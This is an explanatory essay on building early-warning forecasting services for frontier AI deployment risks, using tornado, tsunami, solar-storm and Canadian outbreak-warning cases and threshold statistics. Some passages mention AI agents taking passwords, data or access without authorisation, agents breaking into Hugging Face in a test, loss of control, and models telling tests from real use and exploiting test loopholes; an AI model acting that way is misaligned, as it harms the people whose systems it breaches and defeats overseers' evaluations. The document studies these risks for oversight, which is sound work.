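# Early-warning forecasting services for frontier AI deployment risks

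## What is an early-warning service, and what would one watch for in frontier AI?

An early-warning service is an organisation that continuously monitors a hazard, forecasts it, and warns people who can act. Weather offices do this for tornadoes, and other services cover tsunamis, earthquakes, solar storms, epidemics and famine. The official UN definition, in the *early warning system* entry from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), describes an integrated system of monitoring, forecasting, risk assessment, communication and preparedness that lets people and institutions "take timely action to reduce disaster risks in advance of hazardous events".

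The phrase has also entered the debate about frontier AI, roughly the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023) uses it for a programme of tests proposed by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The tests would look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattack or at deceiving people, and for a model's tendency to use those skills harmfully. The results would inform decisions about training, releasing and securing the model. Such tests give early warning in the way medical screening does. A weather service works rather differently, with staff on shift day and night who follow a hazard as it develops and know whom to call.

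### From forecast to warning

When thunderstorms may cross Oklahoma on a spring evening, forecasters at the Storm Prediction Center, a branch of the US National Weather Service, publish an outlook that morning. It might give a 10 per cent chance of a tornado within 25 miles of any given point. This is a forecast, a statement of how likely an event is in a particular place and period, and quite possibly no tornado will occur.

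By mid-afternoon the air has become more unstable, but nobody has seen a tornado yet. Penn State's course page *Severe Weather Watches and Warnings* says that the centre's forecasters issue a watch at this stage if they find an area where conditions favour an organised outbreak. A tornado watch typically covers many counties, sometimes several states, and people there are asked to go over their emergency plans, check their supplies and be ready to move.

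At ten past six a trained spotter sees a tornado, or the radar picks up signs of one. After this detection, the local forecast office, whose staff know the towns in the storm's path, issues a tornado warning for an area about the size of a city or a small county. The advice now becomes an instruction to go to an interior room on the lowest floor. If a violent tornado touches down, the office can declare a tornado emergency, the service's highest alert.

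Although detection and warning come close together in this story, detection establishes a fact about the storm, while a warning is a message to people about what to do. The National Weather Service also issues warnings for weather that is "imminent, or likely", so a warning can come before any damage.

The same vocabulary works for AI, as some invented examples show. If a developer's logs show an AI agent (a system that uses tools and carries out long tasks with little human help) copying passwords it had no permission to use, the developer has detected an event. An estimate of a 2 per cent chance of such a theft in the next month is a forecast. The service might issue a watch when a model that writes working attack code becomes widely available before anyone has seriously tested its safeguards. It would issue a warning once somebody had used the model to attack hospital networks, or was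 about to, and would tell hospitals what to disconnect.

Test results of Shevlane's kind are one input to a forecast. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that capability tests measure what a model can do, which is not enough to express risk, because risk depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. A worrying test result might justify a watch but would seldom justify a warning, because it doesn't show whether anyone is attempting what the model turned out to be good at.

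### The four parts of a warning system

UNDRR divides a warning system into four parts. The tornado column below is based on the storm example, and the AI column illustrates what each part could consist of.

| Part | For tornadoes | For frontier AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Which counties get tornadoes, and where people live in mobile homes | Which abilities of a model could lead to which harms, and who depends on the model | Forecasters watch the wrong thing or warn the wrong people |
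| Observation and forecasting | Radar, spotters, forecasters | Tests, usage logs, incident reports, and staff who turn them into probabilities | The damage is the first sign of the event |
| Communication | Warnings from an official source by phone, radio and television | An official channel to developers, governments and the operators of hospitals or power grids | The forecast stays in the office |
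| Preparedness to respond | A safe room, and the habit of going to it | An agreed plan for what to restrict, patch or disconnect | People know about the danger and can do little |

A failure in any one of the four parts "could lead to the failure of the whole system", according to UNDRR, because each part depends on the others. If each part works nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain protects people 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 of the time, or about 66 per cent. Improving the forecasting so that it works 99 times in 100 raises the total only to 72 per cent. If nobody has prepared a response, the total is zero however good the forecasts are. These numbers are made up, but the same reasoning counts against spending the whole budget on prediction.

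Different organisations usually run different parts of an early-warning service, and things can go wrong when one hands over to another. In UNDRR's *Early Warnings for All*, the UN programme to extend warnings to every country, UNDRR leads on risk knowledge, while the World Meteorological Organization, the UN agency for weather and climate, leads on observation and forecasting.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a group based largely at Chinese research institutes, assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Most did relatively well on institutions and worse on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Emergency response was another conspicuous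 gap. The assessment used only public information, so a country with good but secret arrangements would score too low. If the assessment is roughly right, though, many governments have an office that could receive a warning about AI but few means of producing one.

### Models, developers and releases

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis written with guidance from over 100 experts, uses "general-purpose" for AI that can perform many kinds of task, from writing text to operating a computer, whereas older systems performed only one. No fixed line separates frontier models from the rest. The World Internet Conference sets no minimum size or amount of training computation, and treats the boundary as moving with the technology and with the tools and permissions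 a model receives.

The developer is the company that trains a frontier model and controls its release. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, which keeps the number of developers small.

An early-warning service should define a release as any change to a model, its tools, its safeguards or its users that could change the model's risk. This is broader than the technology press's usual meaning, the launch of a model with a new name. A developer can make an existing model more dangerous without retraining it, for instance by connecting it to a tool that runs code, loosening a filter, or opening it to new users. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from refinements after a model's initial training and from extra computing power when the model is used. A service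 that counted only new model names would miss much of this.

Many such changes happen where the public cannot see them. Internal deployment, as Kwon and Casper define it in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), means making a system available for use only inside the organisation that developed it. The system is at work, on real tasks, but has no outside customers. There are good reasons for a warning service to count this as deployment:

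- Timing. Stix and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the world's most advanced systems to go to work first inside the companies that build them. A service that starts watching on launch day starts late.
- Weaker safeguards. Companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, Kwon and Casper write, which comply with any request.
- More access. An internal research system may read the company's private code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. A chatbot for the public, built from the same model, can do none of this on the company's servers.
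- Silence. Products on the market generate complaints from users, analysis by researchers and stories in the press. Internal use generates no such signals unless the company chooses to disclose something.

The law on companies' internal use of AI systems is still unclear and incomplete. California and New York passed statutes in 2025 that explicitly address internal use, but Kwon and Casper found that neither defines terms such as "extensively" on which the duties depend. A federal bill from the same year would have given regulators no means of enforcement against a system used only inside its company. Kwon and Casper think the wording of the European Union's AI Act suggests that it covers internal use, while *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the question as open.

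### The hazards

UNDRR uses the term "multi-hazard" for a system that handles several dangers at once. A service for frontier AI would have to be multi-hazard, because the same model can help with both laboratory protocols and malware.

Many specialists worry most that AI will help people develop biological or chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems can already provide expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice build such a weapon. It is hard to judge how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds people back.

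The risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks is less speculative, because criminals and groups with links to governments are using AI in their operations. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same skill to repair their systems, so it is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more.

Agents may also take data, money or computer access that they aren't authorised to have. In the extreme case, loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this, but they used evidence published before December 2025, and OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

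The last hazard is a fault in a widely used model, which can arise without an attacker or a disobedient agent. Companies in many sectors build on the same few models, so a single fault can appear in a bank, a hospital and a government office on the same day. Ziosi and colleagues note that nobody has a standard way to list which products depend on which model. A warning service could therefore know about the fault without knowing whom to tell.

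An early-warning service would need to define what counts as an event in order to score its forecasts. The World Internet Conference defines an AI incident as one in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to consequences such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights or loss of property. This is a workable definition of the harm a warning should prevent, but it leaves out near misses. A warning service would want to record those too, since they may be the only evidence it gets before something serious happens.

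### How AI differs from the weather

A weather service can take its own measurements, but an early-warning service for frontier AI would have to ask developers for the usage logs, unpublished test results and customer lists they hold. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. Some, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have published anonymised statistics about how people use their models, but Ziosi and colleagues describe disclosure overall as limited.

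Ownership also has an advantage, because a developer can restrict a model, go back to an earlier version or shut it down, while forecasters cannot stop a tornado. Developers cannot recall open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. Users can also remove the safeguards from these models more easily and run them on machines that no developer monitors. Warnings about them would have to go to the possible victims, because no one at the source can stop the hazard.

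The hazard also changes much faster than weather does. Tornadoes follow the same physics as they did in 1950, so old records still help. Developers change frontier models every few weeks, counting changes to tools, safeguards and users. Kwon and Casper argue that systems in internal use may change continuously, without scheduled versions to mark the changes. A year of reassuring data may therefore come from a system that no longer exists. Testing the new version can help, but according to Bengio and colleagues, models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in the tests.

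Forecasters also have no usable base rate, meaning no known frequency to start from, for the worst events, such as loss of control or a mass-casualty attack with a weapon that AI helped to build. They have more to work with for AI-enabled fraud and cyberattacks, which are common enough that a service could eventually compare its forecasts with what happened, even if the data on how often they occur are still poor. Ziosi and colleagues suggest that analysts may have to rely on structured questioning of experts where historical data are sparse or absent, and add that the limits of this method for frontier AI remain underexplored. The World Internet Conference considers the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe poorly understood, so it is also unclear which signs the experts should look for.

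Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

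## How does a round-the-clock warning centre work?

Forecasters on a night shift face a version of the evidence dilemma, often with only minutes to resolve it. Warning centres make this manageable by writing rules in advance for which measurement triggers which notice, who may send it and what to ask people to do. The staff on duty apply those rules, use their judgement where the rules leave room, and correct themselves as better data come in.

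### From first signal to cancellation

The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Honolulu, part of the US National Weather Service, warns Hawaii and the US territories in the Pacific and advises other countries around the ocean. On 29 July 2025, a very large earthquake struck off Kamchatka, in the Russian Far East. *PTWC Response as a US TWC*, a set of slides by the centre's director, McCreery, gives the timeline for Hawaii.

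| Time since the earthquake | Hawaii | What the staff had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Tsunami watch | The earthquake's location and a first magnitude of 8.0 |
| 1 hour 18 minutes | Tsunami warning | A wave of 0.9 metres at a deep-ocean sensor, and two computer models |
| 5 hours 45 minutes | First waves arrive | Tide gauges, which eventually showed a maximum of 1.74 metres |
| 9 hours 14 minutes | Warning lowered to an advisory | Waves below the warning level |
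| 19 hours 34 minutes | Advisory cancelled | Waves below the advisory level |

The centre issued the watch before anyone had measured a wave. A tsunami centre cannot wait for a measurement, because the wave may reach the coast nearest the earthquake in less than half an hour. Ten minutes is also too short a time to find a director, so the scientists on duty send the first message on their own authority.

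In the version of *Tsunami Message Number 1* (2025) for Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center said it was still evaluating the threat and asked people to stay alert. Yet it gave an exact time for the earliest possible waves, 2:37 that afternoon, about five hours ahead. It could do this because a tsunami's speed in the open ocean depends on the depth of the water and hardly at all on the size of the wave. The speed is √(g × d), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and d is the depth. In 4,000 metres of water, that is about 200 metres per second, or 700 kilometres an hour. In McCreery's timeline, the tsunami began to affect the islands at 2:37.

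The height of the waves depends on how the sea floor moved, which takes longer to work out. McCreery's companion slides on the messages to other countries, *PTWC Response as a PTWS TSP*, show the estimated magnitude rising from 8.0 to 8.7 after 52 minutes, and later to 8.8. The energy an earthquake releases is proportional to 10 to the power of 1.5 times its magnitude, so this earthquake released about 16 times as much energy as the first message implied.

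Better data lowered the alert level in some places. A second US centre, the National Tsunami Warning Center in Alaska, covers the North American coast. It began with an advisory for part of the Aleutian Islands, and its *Public Tsunami Message Number 1* (2025) cautioned that the figures came from a rapid preliminary assessment and might change. Within an hour of the earthquake, the centre had raised the advisory to a warning and put the coast as far as Mexico under a watch. An hour later, once it had its first wave forecast, it cancelled the watch for a long stretch of southern Alaska and replaced the watch from British Columbia southwards with an advisory.

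The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Honolulu has no authority outside the United States. Its first message to foreign governments opened with a notice that the message was for information only and that national authorities would set the alert level for each country. The same shift staff could therefore put Hawaii under a warning but could only advise Japan. An international AI centre could work the same way, assessing a threat for everybody while each government decided what to order.

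Countries around the Pacific rehearse with simulated earthquakes in exercises called PacWave, and real events are reviewed afterwards. UNESCO/IOC's *PTWS Post-event Brief* (2025) is the agenda of a meeting held two weeks after the Kamchatka earthquake. It lists reports from the warning centres, then from Russia, Japan and other countries, and finally a discussion of lessons learned. McCreery listed his own centre's problems, including the changing magnitude, a message without its maps and a missing forecast for Honduras. He also noted that the forecast that best matched the deep-ocean sensors had assumed the wrong kind of fault movement, an error that comparing only forecast and observed heights would not have revealed.

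### How many people does it take?

The notices for Hawaii spanned more than 19 hours, so no single shift could have handled them. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one seat filled takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people working 40 hours a week each, even if nobody is ever ill, on holiday or on a course.

If each person spends 11 weeks of the year on leave, off sick or in training, they average about 31.5 hours a week on shift instead of 40, and filling one seat around the clock takes 5.3 people. Adding a half-hour overlap at each of three daily handovers, so that the person leaving can brief the one arriving, raises the figure to about 5.7. These figures exclude managers and the people who maintain the software.

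A warning centre usually needs more than one seat. The Space Environment Center, the US centre for solar storms, staffed two seats day and night, one for a forecaster and one for an operations specialist, according to a 2004 copy of its *Welcome to the SEC Space Weather Operations Home Page*. On the assumptions above, filling both seats takes 11 or 12 people.

Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network, which searches the world's news for signs of outbreaks, had eleven analysts but did not run around the clock. Bloodworth, Breton and Gully (2021), in *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report*, found that analysts worked from 6 am to midnight on weekdays and from 2 pm to midnight on Sundays, or 100 of the week's 168 hours. Software kept collecting articles while the analysts were away, but nobody read them between midnight on Friday and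 Sunday afternoon. Eleven analysts could just about have kept two people on duty all week, but the network worked in nine languages, so it presumably wanted more than two on at a time.

Its shifts also show how routine work can take time away from monitoring. At 6 am, the morning team picked up the evening team's draft of a daily report. A duty officer and a senior epidemiologist checked it, and it went out by 8:30. The morning team then started on the next report and handed it over at 2 pm. Bloodworth and colleagues concluded that the report left the analysts little time for anything else.

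The whole network cost about 2.7 million Canadian dollars in 2020–21, including news subscriptions. An AI warning service would have to pay for staff with scarcer skills, and probably for on-call specialists in biology and computer security. Even if it cost several times as much, that would be a small fraction of the cost of building a leading model.

### Tornadoes: who may send what

The Storm Prediction Center handles watches, while local offices issue tornado warnings. Under the National Weather Service's *WFO Severe Weather Products Specification* (2023), an office should warn when radar, reliable reports, or both indicate a tornado or a developing tornado.

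A forecaster draws the threatened area on a map, as a shape with between 3 and 20 corners, then chooses the source of the information from a short list, such as radar, trained spotters or police, and selects a damage category. The software fills in sentences that the service wrote long before the storm, so nobody has to write them in a hurry in the middle of the night. For an ordinary tornado warning, the text includes a statement that mobile homes will be damaged or destroyed and an instruction to the public that begins "TAKE COVER NOW!"

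Tornado warnings last between 15 and 45 minutes. If the tornado is likely to continue, the office must issue a new warning. This limit suits a short-lived hazard, since a mistaken warning soon lapses even if nobody cancels it.

Forecasters who suspect a tornado but aren't confident enough to warn of one can add the line "tornado possible" to a severe thunderstorm warning, if the storm meets the wind or hail criterion. An AI warning service could add a similar line to a cyberattack warning when it has good evidence of the attack but only suspects that an AI agent is running it.

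A tornado emergency has stricter rules than an ordinary warning. It requires a severe threat to life, catastrophic damage under way or imminent, and a sighting or strong radar evidence of a damaging tornado. The shift leader must also agree, and the National Weather Service says the decision should "never be a single forecaster's choice". This implies that one forecaster may send an ordinary warning alone. The difference seems sensible, because a five-minute delay can make an ordinary warning useless, whereas people about to receive a tornado emergency have usually been warned already.

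Forecasters practise on simulators that replay radar data from past storms, and many states hold an annual drill in which schools and offices take shelter. After a real storm, staff gather reports, inspect the damage and check whether a tornado occurred inside the warned area while the warning was in force. They then calculate the hit rate (the share of tornadoes that a warning preceded) and the false-alarm ratio (the share of warnings that no tornado followed).

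### Solar storms: expected or measured?

The Space Weather Prediction Center in Boulder, Colorado, watches for eruptions on the Sun that can disrupt radio, satellites and power grids. The National Weather Service's *Space Weather Products* (2024) sets out four kinds of notice:

- A watch goes out up to three days ahead, when forecasters expect a magnetic storm above a set strength.
- A warning means that a threshold is about to be crossed. Forecasters need a high level of confidence to issue one.
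- An alert means that instruments have recorded the crossing.
- A summary follows when some kinds of event are over, with the start, peak and end times.

The centre does not issue all four for every hazard. It issues watches for magnetic storms because, as the Space Weather Prediction Center explains, the cloud of solar material that causes them takes time to reach the Earth. For flares, it issues only alerts and summaries. A flare's X-rays travel at the speed of light, so radio reception on the sunlit side of the Earth starts to suffer as soon as anyone can see the flare. In an example from October 2022, the X-rays crossed the threshold at 02:18 and the centre issued the alert at 02:20.

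AI hazards would also differ in how much warning time they allow. A developer usually knows a release date in advance, which leaves time for a watch. If an AI agent can copy a company's passwords in a few minutes, the warning service may only be able to send a fast alert.

Most of the centre's notices carry a level from one of three public scales, for radio blackouts, radiation storms and magnetic storms. The magnetic scale rests on the K-index, which measures disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field from 0 to 9. For the operator of a power grid, the levels mean roughly this:

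| Level | K-index | Possible effects on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | 5 | Weak fluctuations |
| G2 | 6 | Voltage alarms at high latitudes |
| G3 | 7 | Voltage needs correcting, and some protective devices give false alarms |
| G4 | 8 | Widespread voltage problems, and protective systems disconnect equipment by mistake |
| G5 | 9 | Some grids may collapse, and transformers may suffer damage |

The table lets a grid company write its own plan for each level without understanding the physics of the Sun. Airlines and satellite operators can do the same for the effects that matter to them. AI has no comparable scale from which a hospital or a bank could learn what a given level means for its own equipment.

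The duty forecaster needs little judgement to send an alert, because an instrument reading determines whether to send one. Watches and warnings take more judgement, and forecasters sometimes have to withdraw them. Britain's Met Office, in *Space weather warnings explained*, lets a forecaster cancel a notice when actual or forecast conditions have changed so much that the forecaster no longer considers it valid.

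Summaries help with scoring because they record what happened in a form anyone can compare with the forecast. US agencies held a two-day drill for an extreme solar storm in May 2024. A real G5 storm, the first in about two decades, arrived the next day.

### Japan, March 2011

The Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first tsunami warning only three minutes after the earthquake of 11 March 2011, but its forecast was much too low. The agency estimated the magnitude at 7.9 and predicted waves of 6 metres in Miyagi prefecture and 3 metres in Iwate and Fukushima. The actual magnitude was about 9.0, which means the earthquake released some 45 times as much energy as estimated, and waves in many places were over 10 metres high.

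The quick estimate had saturated. It relied on relatively fast seismic vibrations, which an instrument can measure within a couple of minutes. In a giant earthquake, the fault keeps breaking for minutes, and much of the additional energy goes into slower waves. Beyond a magnitude of about 8, the fast vibrations hardly get stronger, so the estimate can barely distinguish a very large earthquake from a gigantic one. The agency had a better method that used the slow waves, but the shaking exceeded the range of its most suitable instruments in Japan.

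The agency saw from offshore buoys that the tsunami was larger than forecast. Twenty-eight minutes after the earthquake, it raised the forecast to 10 metres for Miyagi and 6 metres for Iwate and Fukushima, then raised the forecasts again. By then many places had lost power, and some residents never heard the corrections. Others had heard the earlier forecast of 3 metres and trusted their sea walls.

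Since 2013, when an earthquake may exceed magnitude 8 and its true size is uncertain, the agency has based its first warning on the worst case for that area. The warning describes the expected waves as "huge" or "high" instead of giving a height in metres. The agency adds heights once it has an estimate it trusts.

The Honolulu centre's first magnitude estimate for the Kamchatka earthquake was also far too low, but it did much less damage. McCreery's timeline shows that the first message listed Russia and Japan as threatened and did not forecast wave heights, and Hawaii had more than five hours to receive corrections.

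Tests of AI models can also saturate. If several models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores no longer show how much more capable one is than another. A service that relies on such a test should follow the Japanese example and leave out the reassuring number.

### Canada, 2019 and 2020

Canada's public health warning system failed at an administrative step. The Global Public Health Intelligence Network sent a daily report to Canadian officials and emailed alerts to nearly a thousand people, more than half of them outside Canada. Each alert linked to a single news article about a possible health threat abroad and meant that the matter deserved a look. Canada's Auditor General, quoted by CTV News, compared the alert to a household smoke detector.

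The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Interim report for the review of the Global Public Health Intelligence Network* (2021) gives the number of alerts the network sent each year. It sent 887 in 2009, the year of the swine flu pandemic, and between 21 and 90 in most other years of the decade. It sent one in 2019 and two in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

Early in 2019, managers had moved the approval of alerts up to a vice-president of the agency. Bloodworth and colleagues found emails in which analysts and managers discussed the coming change, but no written instructions for getting an alert approved under it. They couldn't establish who had ordered the change, or why. They heard that some senior leaders worried that foreign readers would take alerts as the official position of the Canadian government. Some of the managers directly above the network couldn't explain what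 alerts were for.

The word "alert" may have added to the confusion. In World Health Organization guidance, an alert concerns an event that somebody has verified, assessed for risk and judged to need a response. The Canadian analysts only detected events and did some initial checking, so by that standard they were sending "signals". A vice-president who thought an alert amounted to an official finding had some reason to be cautious.

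An analyst on duty spotted the reports of pneumonia in Wuhan at 10:30 pm on 30 December 2019, an hour and a half before the evening shift ended. Other outbreak-monitoring services found them the same day, and the panel saw no evidence that the network could have found them earlier. The next morning's daily report included the news, and the Canadian agency's president and chief public health officer acted on a special report on 1 January. But the network's international subscribers received neither the daily report nor an alert.

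Auditors told a committee of the House of Commons of Canada (2021) that the network's failure to issue an alert went against its own criteria. CTV News reported that the analysts never proposed an alert about the new disease, even after suspected cases had reached Canada, so the vice-president had none to sign. Perhaps they had stopped asking because they expected a refusal. The panel called the effect of the 2019 decision on the team "corrosive", which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. A record of rejected requests would have left out alerts that the analysts never proposed.

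The leaders' worry about official positions was reasonable. An AI service inside a ministry would have even more reason to worry, because a notice about a company's model could look like a government accusation. The Honolulu centre handles the same problem with a standing notice at the top of its messages to other countries, and its duty scientists remain free to send them. It also sent 24 international messages about Kamchatka in under 27 hours, so governments could follow each correction. The Canadian network had no regular way to tell foreign subscribers that an earlier alert was wrong, which made every alert a more serious decision than it needed to be.

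The agency finally wrote down a procedure in autumn 2020. Analysts on shift discuss a signal with the senior epidemiologist, using set criteria, then briefly explain aloud why an alert is justified to their office director, who approves it. Bloodworth and colleagues welcomed this and suggested that the agency consider moving approval down one more step, to the network's own manager.

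## How likely must an event be before a warning is issued?

An analyst who has to justify an alert aloud, as the Canadian analysts now do, needs to know how likely an event must be to warrant one. Requiring it to be more likely than not is usually too strict. If disconnecting a hospital's records system for an hour would do little harm and a break-in would be ruinous, the hospital should disconnect it even when a break-in is unlikely. The right threshold depends on how much harm false alarms and missed events do, and calculating it starts with counting both.

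### Counting the mistakes

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast whether each district would have tornadoes. Kennedy, Brooks and Correia credit him in *NWS Tornado Warnings* with using a two-by-two table for this purpose. His results were as follows.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
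| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's hit rate was 28 ÷ 51, or 55 per cent, and his false-alarm ratio was 72 ÷ 100, or 72 per cent. His false-positive rate, the share of tornado-free cases in which he forecast a tornado, was 72 ÷ 2,752, or 2.6 per cent.

The same 72 mistakes produce a high false-alarm ratio but a low false-positive rate. The two measures are easy to confuse because the literature uses the terms inconsistently. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, use "false alarm rate" for the share of warnings that no event followed, while many other writers use it for the share of periods without an event that had a warning.

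Finley preferred a fourth measure, the share of all forecasts that were correct, which was 96.6 per cent. A critic soon pointed out that he would have scored 98.2 per cent by forecasting "no tornado" every time. This measure can mislead in the same way when applied to AI monitors. If fewer than one in a thousand conversations are dangerous, a monitor that classifies 99.9 per cent of conversations correctly scores lower than one that never raises an alarm.

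Finley had to say yes or no, but the evidence for a tornado ranges from faint to overwhelming. A forecaster therefore has to pick a threshold, the strength of evidence at which to warn. In *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, Brooks and Correia (2018) model the strength of the evidence as two overlapping bell curves, one for storms that produce a tornado and one for storms that don't. The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, measures how well forecasters can tell the two kinds of storm apart. For US tornado warnings around 2010, they estimate this distance at between 1 and 1.35.

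Suppose it is 1.35 and that one suspicious storm in ten produces a tornado, which is also their assumption. Forecasters can then choose among results like these:

| Evidence needed to warn | Hit rate | False-positive rate | False-alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90% | 47% | 83% |
| Moderate | 70% | 20% | 72% |
| Strong | 50% | 9% | 61% |
| Very strong | 30% | 3% | 48% |

Plotting the hit rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, trace it to radar operators in the Second World War. Changing the threshold moves forecasters to another point on the same curve, while better radar or better science raises the whole curve, so they get a higher hit rate at the same false-positive rate.

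The area under the curve measures forecasting skill, from 0.5 for random guessing to 1 for perfect forecasts. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen tornado storm showed stronger evidence than a randomly chosen harmless one, and in this example it is about 0.83. The area is useful for comparing two forecasting methods but not for choosing a threshold, which requires knowing how much harm missed tornadoes and false alarms do.

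### The cost-loss rule

Roulston and Smith derive the standard rule from Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf. Let C be the cost of protecting the flock, L the loss if a wolf comes and nobody protects it, and p the probability that a wolf is there. If the boy keeps quiet, the village loses p × L on average. If he calls, it pays C whether there is a wolf or not. He should therefore call when C is less than p × L, or in other words when

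p > C/L.

It costs $60 for six villagers to run uphill for an hour, at $10 each. Three sheep at $200 each are worth $600. The probability threshold is therefore 60 ÷ 600, or 10 per cent. At a probability of 5 per cent, the expected loss is $30 and the villagers should keep working. At 20 per cent, it is $120 and they should run.

If the boy judges probabilities well and follows this rule, as many as 90 per cent of his alarms could be false, and the village would still be better off than with a boy who waited for a higher probability. A high false-alarm ratio therefore doesn't prove that the forecasting is bad, and may just mean that protection takes little effort.

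L should include only the damage that protection would prevent. For example, backing up a hospital's data does not help patients whose operations are delayed by a cyberattack, so L for backups is smaller than the total loss from the attack.

Under this rule, Finley's table shows who could have used his forecasts. A tornado occurred 28 per cent of the time when he forecast one, and 0.85 per cent of the time (23 in 2,703) when he forecast none. Anyone whose C/L lay between those two figures should have taken shelter only when he forecast a tornado. Someone with a C/L of 40 per cent should never have taken shelter, because a tornado was too unlikely even when he forecast one. Someone with a C/L of 0.5 per cent should have taken shelter every day, whatever he forecast. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, states that forecasts are worth most to a user whose C/L equals the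 base rate, which was 1.8 per cent in Finley's case.

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* uses the same model to explore how much the benefit of a forecast varies between users. This variation is a problem for a service that sends everyone the same yes-or-no warning. If a bank can switch to a backup system for almost nothing but a hospital has to cancel surgery, no single threshold suits both. Roulston and Smith suggest publishing the probability and letting each user apply their own threshold. A bank with a risk department could decide whether to act on a 3 per cent chance of attack, but a small clinic would probably still want to be told what to do.

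With frontier AI, the party that pays the cost of protection (C) may not be the one that suffers the loss it would prevent (L). A developer that suspends a model loses revenue, but if it keeps the model running, other people may bear most of the damage. If the developer counts only its own losses, its C/L will be much higher than the public's, and it will want a higher probability threshold for warnings.

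### What rarity does to an alarm

A hypothetical service watches for a dangerous event with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 per day, or about once in 27 years. It has a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, far better than the tornado forecasters achieved in the example above.

Over a million days there would be 100 events and 999,900 days without one. The service would raise an alarm for 90 of the events and on 9,999 of the quiet days. Of these 10,089 alarms, 90 would be real, or about 1 in 112.

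This follows from the huge number of quiet days, each of which is a chance to be wrong. A perfect hit rate would hardly help, since 1 alarm in 101 would then be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to 0.009 per cent, or about one false alarm in 30 years. A service that watched a single system would need some 90 years without any false alarm to demonstrate such a low rate with reasonable confidence. (All this treats each day as a fresh test. Evidence that builds up over weeks calls for sequential tests, which work differently.)

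The service is still useful, because an alarm raises the probability of an event from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 112, a factor of almost 90, and there are only three or four alarms a year. The cost-loss rule justifies any response that costs less than 1/112 of the loss it would prevent. Waking an engineer surely meets that test, but shutting down a model that thousands of businesses rely on may not.

### Adding a second check

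The engineer runs a second check. Suppose it is as accurate as the original screen, with a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and that its errors are independent of the screen's. It passes 81 of the 90 real alarms and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so about 45 per cent of the alarms that pass both checks are real.

The check does so much better than the screen because it starts from a base rate of 1 in 112 instead of 1 in 10,000. The check can also be expensive, because the service needs it only about once in 99 days. A cheap program can do the screening, and specialists can spend a whole night on the few cases it finds. The overall hit rate falls from 90 to 81 per cent, because either step can miss an event.

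This depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If both use the same faulty log, the second will often repeat the first one's error. The same may happen if two AI monitors were trained on similar data, or if the engineer knows that the screen has already flagged an attack. In the table below, the second check still confirms 90 per cent of the real alarms, but the share of false alarms it confirms varies.

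| False alarms that the check repeats | False alarms left per million days | Chance that a confirmed alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 100 | 45%, or 1 in 2.2 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 7.5%, or 1 in 13 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1.6%, or 1 in 63 |

If the second check repeats half of the screen's false alarms, it adds little. The service should give the second analyst different data and withhold the screen's result until the analyst has reached a conclusion. It should also measure how often the two checks agree on cases known to be harmless, because nobody can infer that from the accuracy of each check alone.

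Tornado watches and warnings work somewhat like a screen and a check. *Evaluation of NWS Watch and Warning Performance*, which covers 1997 to 2007, found that warnings caught a much larger share of tornadoes when a watch was already in force, but with only slightly fewer false alarms. Perhaps local forecasters warn on weaker evidence once a watch is out, using the extra information to catch more tornadoes rather than to avoid false alarms.

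### Better forecasters or a different threshold?

US forecasters warned in advance of 26 per cent of tornadoes in 1986, 70 per cent by 2011 and 50 per cent by 2016. The fall in this hit rate after 2011 is not enough on its own to show that the National Weather Service got much worse at its job.

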